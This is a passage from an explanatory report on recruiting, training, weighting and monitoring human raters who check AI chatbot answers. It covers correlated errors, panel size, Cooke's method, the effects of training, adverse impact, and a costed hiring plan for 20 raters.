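### Errors that everyone makes

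Averaging works because one person's error tends to offset another's. If everybody makes the same error, nothing offsets it.

Suppose each rater is right on 80% of items, but 10% of the items contain an invented legal citation that fools all of them. Each rater is then right on 89% of the other items. A majority vote of three gets 87% of all items right, a vote of five gets 89%, and adding more raters can't raise this above 90%.

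Adding raters makes a majority vote less accurate when most raters are wrong. In the emissions experiment on people who check AI output, participants caught only 31% of the errors that required an understanding of the accounting rules. A majority vote among three such people, each judging independently, would catch 23% of these errors, and a vote among five would catch 18%. One person who understood the rules would do better than either panel.

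This may be why large groups sometimes do worse than small ones. *The wisdom of (smaller) crowds* (2016) reports research by Mirta Galesic and colleagues, who found that groups of about five to seven are likely to outperform larger ones on qualitative decisions, such as which diagnosis fits a patient's symptoms. A few votes are already enough on easy questions, so adding more people mainly makes the majority more likely to be wrong on hard ones.

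### How many raters each item needs

*Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) describes a Google study of how best to divide a budget between more items and more raters per item. The researchers simulated comparisons of two AI models that differed in quality and measured how reliably each design detected the difference. They varied the number of items from 100 to 50,000 and the number of raters per item from 1 to 500. The simulator used real ratings of subjective material, including 107,620 social media comments rated for toxicity and 350 chatbot conversations rated for safety.

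Korn and Welty conclude that the usual one to five raters per item are often too few, and that reliable results often need more than ten. Adding items generally helps more than adding raters if the developer wants to measure how often a model matches the majority's answer, but capturing the range of opinion requires more raters per item. With the right balance of items and raters, about 1,000 ratings in total can be enough.

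The advice to use more than ten raters therefore applies mainly to contested questions, where the developer also wants to learn how raters disagree. When answers can be checked, it should usually be better to spend the money on a few good raters and more items.

### Averaging a few selected judges

Employers can average the judgements of their best few raters, rather than rely on the single best rater or average everyone. Mannes, Soll and Larrick (2012) tested this in *The Wisdom of Small Crowds*, an early draft of a paper they published two years later. They ranked judges by past accuracy and averaged the estimates of the top few. Their data were 40 sets of numerical estimates from laboratory studies, with nearly 1,400 participants, and about 28,000 forecasts of the US economy by professional economists.

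The table shows each method's average error as a share of a typical individual's error, so lower is better. The small groups had two to ten members.

| Method | Laboratory estimates | Economists' forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Most accurate judge last time | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Most accurate judge over a longer record | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Average of everyone | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| Average of a small group, chosen on last time | 0.66 | 0.74 |
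| Average of a small group, chosen on a longer record | 0.58 | 0.76 |

Small groups clearly beat the single best judge in every comparison. Their advantage over the average of everyone's judgements was smaller, and the mean advantage was statistically significant only for economists chosen on their latest forecasts.

The single best judge did badly because past accuracy is partly luck. Mannes and colleagues cite Sung Won Sohn, the most accurate of roughly 50 economists in a *Wall Street Journal* survey for the second half of 2005. In the next six months, his forecasts of growth and inflation ranked 34th and 32nd. A small group is safer because the employer needs to identify only some of the better judges, not the best one. Soll (2013) notes that relying on one expert can work well if judges differ widely in skill and the employer can identify one of the better ones.

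*The wisdom of select crowds* (2014) covered 90 data sets and recommended groups of five. *The Wisdom of Smaller, Smarter Crowds* similarly found that small groups of fantasy football players, identified in advance, could beat the larger crowd. An employer with 20 raters could therefore send its hardest items to the five whose past ratings best matched reference answers, and share routine items among all 20.

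People tend to underrate averaging. In the draft by Mannes and colleagues, 96 people read about five forecasters whose typical errors ranged from 10 to 50. When asked how far off the average of the five forecasts would be, 67 said 30, the average of the errors. It would usually be less, because forecasts that were too high would partly offset those that were too low. An employer who makes the same mistake will spend too much effort looking for one outstanding rater.

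### Weighting judges by their answers to test questions

An analyst can give weaker judges less weight instead of leaving them out. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed the best-known method for this. Researchers have used it to combine expert opinions on risks such as nuclear accidents and volcanic eruptions. Experts answer the questions of interest along with test questions whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. For each question, they give a middle estimate and a range they think has a 90% chance of containing the truth.

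Cooke's method scores each expert on calibration and informativeness. Calibration is whether the truth falls inside the expert's ranges, and on each side of their middle estimates, about as often as it should. Informativeness is how narrow the ranges are. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if the calibration score is below a cut-off.

In practice, calibration affects an expert's weight much more than informativeness does. Suppose one expert's ranges contain nine of ten true answers, four below her middle estimate and five above. Her calibration score is about 0.68. A second expert gives much narrower ranges, which contain only four of the ten answers, with three of the others above his ranges and three below. His calibration score is about 0.002. Even if his informativeness score is three times hers, she gets over 100 times his weight.

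Such extreme weights are reasonable when there are enough test questions and they closely resemble the real ones. With only ten test questions, a lucky expert could decide the answer almost alone, which brings back the problem of relying on one person. Huang, Broomell and Golman, in *Getting More Wisdom from the Crowd*, cite earlier work showing that a simple average varies less than a weighted average with weights estimated by regression, and that averaging only the best performers works well in practice.

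In *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*, David Budescu and Eva Chen compared the group's accuracy with and without each judge, and gave weight only to judges who improved it. With 1,233 judges and almost 200 current events, they report that this was more accurate than weighting everyone equally or weighting people by their own accuracy. Someone who errs in the opposite direction from everyone else can improve the average despite an ordinary record. Similarly, a red-teamer who finds few problems is valuable if the rest of the team missed them.

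### Training raters to a common standard

Frame-of-reference training teaches raters what each point on a scale means. A trainer explains the scale and gives examples of good and bad performance. The raters then rate a practice case, compare their ratings, and hear the reasons for an expert's score. A session can take as little as 45 minutes.

*Rater training revisited* (Roch, Woehr and colleagues, 2012) pooled over four times as many studies as a 1994 meta-analysis and found that this training makes ratings more accurate. It helped raters most in telling stronger performances from weaker ones on each quality and in noticing what people actually did. People who compare chatbot answers need much the same skills.

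It is less clear which part of the training works. *Rater training*, an experiment with a stricter control group than usual, found that practice ratings improved accuracy, and feedback on them improved it further. The lesson about the standard made raters agree more but did not make them more accurate than the control group, so judging the training by agreement alone would have made the lesson look successful.

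Maniar, in *The effect of rater training on the reliability and validity*, randomly assigned 47 surgeons to frame-of-reference training or no training, then had them assess trainees' stitching and knot-tying. The training had no significant effect, but the surgeons may already have shared a standard, and a trial of this size would have reliably detected only a large effect, of about 0.8 standard deviations.

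*Effectiveness of Training in Organizations* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 2003) pooled studies of all kinds of workplace training and found that it improved people's behaviour at work by an average of 0.62 standard deviations. Selecting people with a work sample that has a validity of 0.33 produces a gain that large only if the employer can hire about one applicant in 13. This rough comparison slightly favours selection, because the 0.33 includes a correction for unreliable performance measures. However, training people to judge may produce smaller gains than this average, since it improved lie detection by only a third of a standard deviation and conventional training did not help journal reviewers.

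Training is likely to work better than selection when the employer has to hire a large share of its applicants, or when a written guide and a few dozen practice items can teach the standard. Selection is likely to work better when the skill takes years to learn. For example, an employer that needs raters to recognise subtle errors in merger contracts has to find people who already can, because nobody can teach that skill in an afternoon.

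Selection and training also work together, though training may narrow the differences between people, leaving less for selection to gain. Training needs more care on contested questions, because teaching everyone one standard removes the disagreement that the ratings were supposed to record. If the standard is wrong, training also creates a shared error that averaging can't remove.

### What selection costs

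#### Differences between groups

Selection can exclude some groups more than others. Sackett and colleagues list the average gap between White and Black Americans' scores on each type of test. The last two columns of the table show what these gaps would mean for hiring, assuming both groups' scores follow bell curves with the same spread.

| Test | Gap in standard deviations | Black applicants hired if 10% of White applicants are | Black applicants hired if 50% of White applicants are |
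|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive ability | 0.79 | 1.9% | 21% |
| Work sample | 0.67 | 2.5% | 25% |
| Job knowledge | 0.54 | 3.4% | 29% |
| Structured interview | 0.23 | 6.5% | 41% |

Under a long-standing American rule of thumb, it is a warning sign if one group's hiring rate is below four fifths of another's. By that standard, all four tests would raise a concern when the employer hires very selectively, and only the structured interview would pass when the employer hires half the applicants.

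Work samples therefore don't avoid the problem, although they seem fairer because they resemble the job. The average gap comes from other occupations, so an employer should measure the gap on its own test. It should also remove from the test anything the job doesn't need, such as a tight time limit or difficult wording. Sackett and colleagues point out that people can improve at work samples and knowledge tests through study and practice. Giving all applicants the rating guide and some practice items in advance would let them do so.

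An employer that combines several methods can also leave out the ability test. Sackett and colleagues compared combinations with the same number of methods and found that those without an ability test were on average about as valid as those with one.

#### A narrower panel

A test can also select people who think alike, which makes their errors more similar and averaging less useful. If raters' errors have a correlation of *c*, averaging *k* of them multiplies the error variance by

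(1 + (*k* − 1)*c*) / *k*.

If five raters' errors correlate at 0.10, the average of their ratings has 0.28 of a single rater's error variance. Suppose a strict test selects raters whose typical error is 10% smaller, but whose errors correlate at 0.30 because they all have the same training. Each has 0.81 of an ordinary rater's error variance, and averaging five of them reduces that to 0.81 × 0.44 = 0.36, which is still higher than the ordinary panel's 0.28.

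The correlations here are illustrative, but an employer can calculate real ones from reference items that several raters have answered. If two raters nearly always miss the same items, it makes sense not to put them on the same panel.

### A plan for hiring 20 raters from 200 applicants

Suppose a developer needs 20 people to check chatbot answers for factual errors, and 200 apply. The questions have verifiable answers, so the developer wants the most accurate applicants.

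The developer starts with a 15-minute screen containing a few easy items and an instruction that only attentive readers will notice. The screen is meant to remove careless applicants, not to rank the rest, and in this example it leaves 100 people. It takes applicants 50 hours in total, so it should be no longer than necessary.

These 100 people take a paid work sample test lasting about three hours. They spend the first 45 minutes learning the rating guide and getting feedback on practice items, so that people new to the work aren't at a disadvantage. They then check 80 answers, about half of which contain errors like those the developer's own system makes. Three experts independently checked 150 candidate items, and the test uses only those on which all three agreed. The developer scores hits and false alarms separately and hires the 20 people who are best at telling right answers from wrong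 ones.

With a validity of 0.33, the gain is 0.46 standard deviations if the screen did no better than chance and 0.58 if it removed nobody who would have made the top 20. That would raise average accuracy from 80% to about 83% or 84%. The increase could be larger because 0.33 is an average for ordinary jobs, and this test closely matches the work.

At $25 an hour, the work sample costs $7,500. If the experts need three minutes per item and charge $100 an hour, they add $2,250, for a total of $9,750, or just under $500 per person hired. Twenty raters who each work 1,600 hours a year cost $800,000, so selection adds about 1%, while having a second person rate every item would double the cost. But for a one-week project, the raters would cost only $20,000, and the money spent on selection would buy a second rating for almost half the items. A short project should therefore use a cheaper test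 and spend more on extra ratings.

#### Scoring on the job

After hiring, the developer mixes five new, unmarked reference items into each rater's work every day, so each person answers 100 in 20 working days. Early scores are mostly luck, so the developer should not react too quickly to a bad one. If the team averages 83% and one rater gets 70% on the first ten items, the best estimate of that rater's true accuracy is still about 80%. If the rater still has 70% after 100 items, the estimate is about 73%, which is a good reason to offer more training or easier work.

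The developer could also hire 25 people for a paid trial month and keep the 20 who do best on the hidden items, as long as it tells them this beforehand. Even if the screen did no better than chance, the total gain would be about 0.72 standard deviations, compared with 0.46 for hiring 20 straight away. Dropping only the bottom fifth helps this much because 100 items from the job itself measure accuracy far better than an average hiring test predicts it.

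If raters also give quality scores, the developer needs to check whether some raters are harsher or more lenient than others. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish recommend three to five raters per item, with enough overlap in the items they rate to connect all the raters. If one team rates only legal answers and another rates only medical ones, nobody can tell whether low legal scores mean bad answers or strict raters. Rotating people between teams solves this.

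Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish also suggest flagging the strictest 2.5% of raters and the most lenient 2.5%. That suits a large workforce, but in a team of 20 it would always flag the strictest and the most lenient rater, however similar the team was. A small team should decide in advance how large a difference in severity matters, such as half a point on a seven-point scale, and investigate only raters who exceed it.
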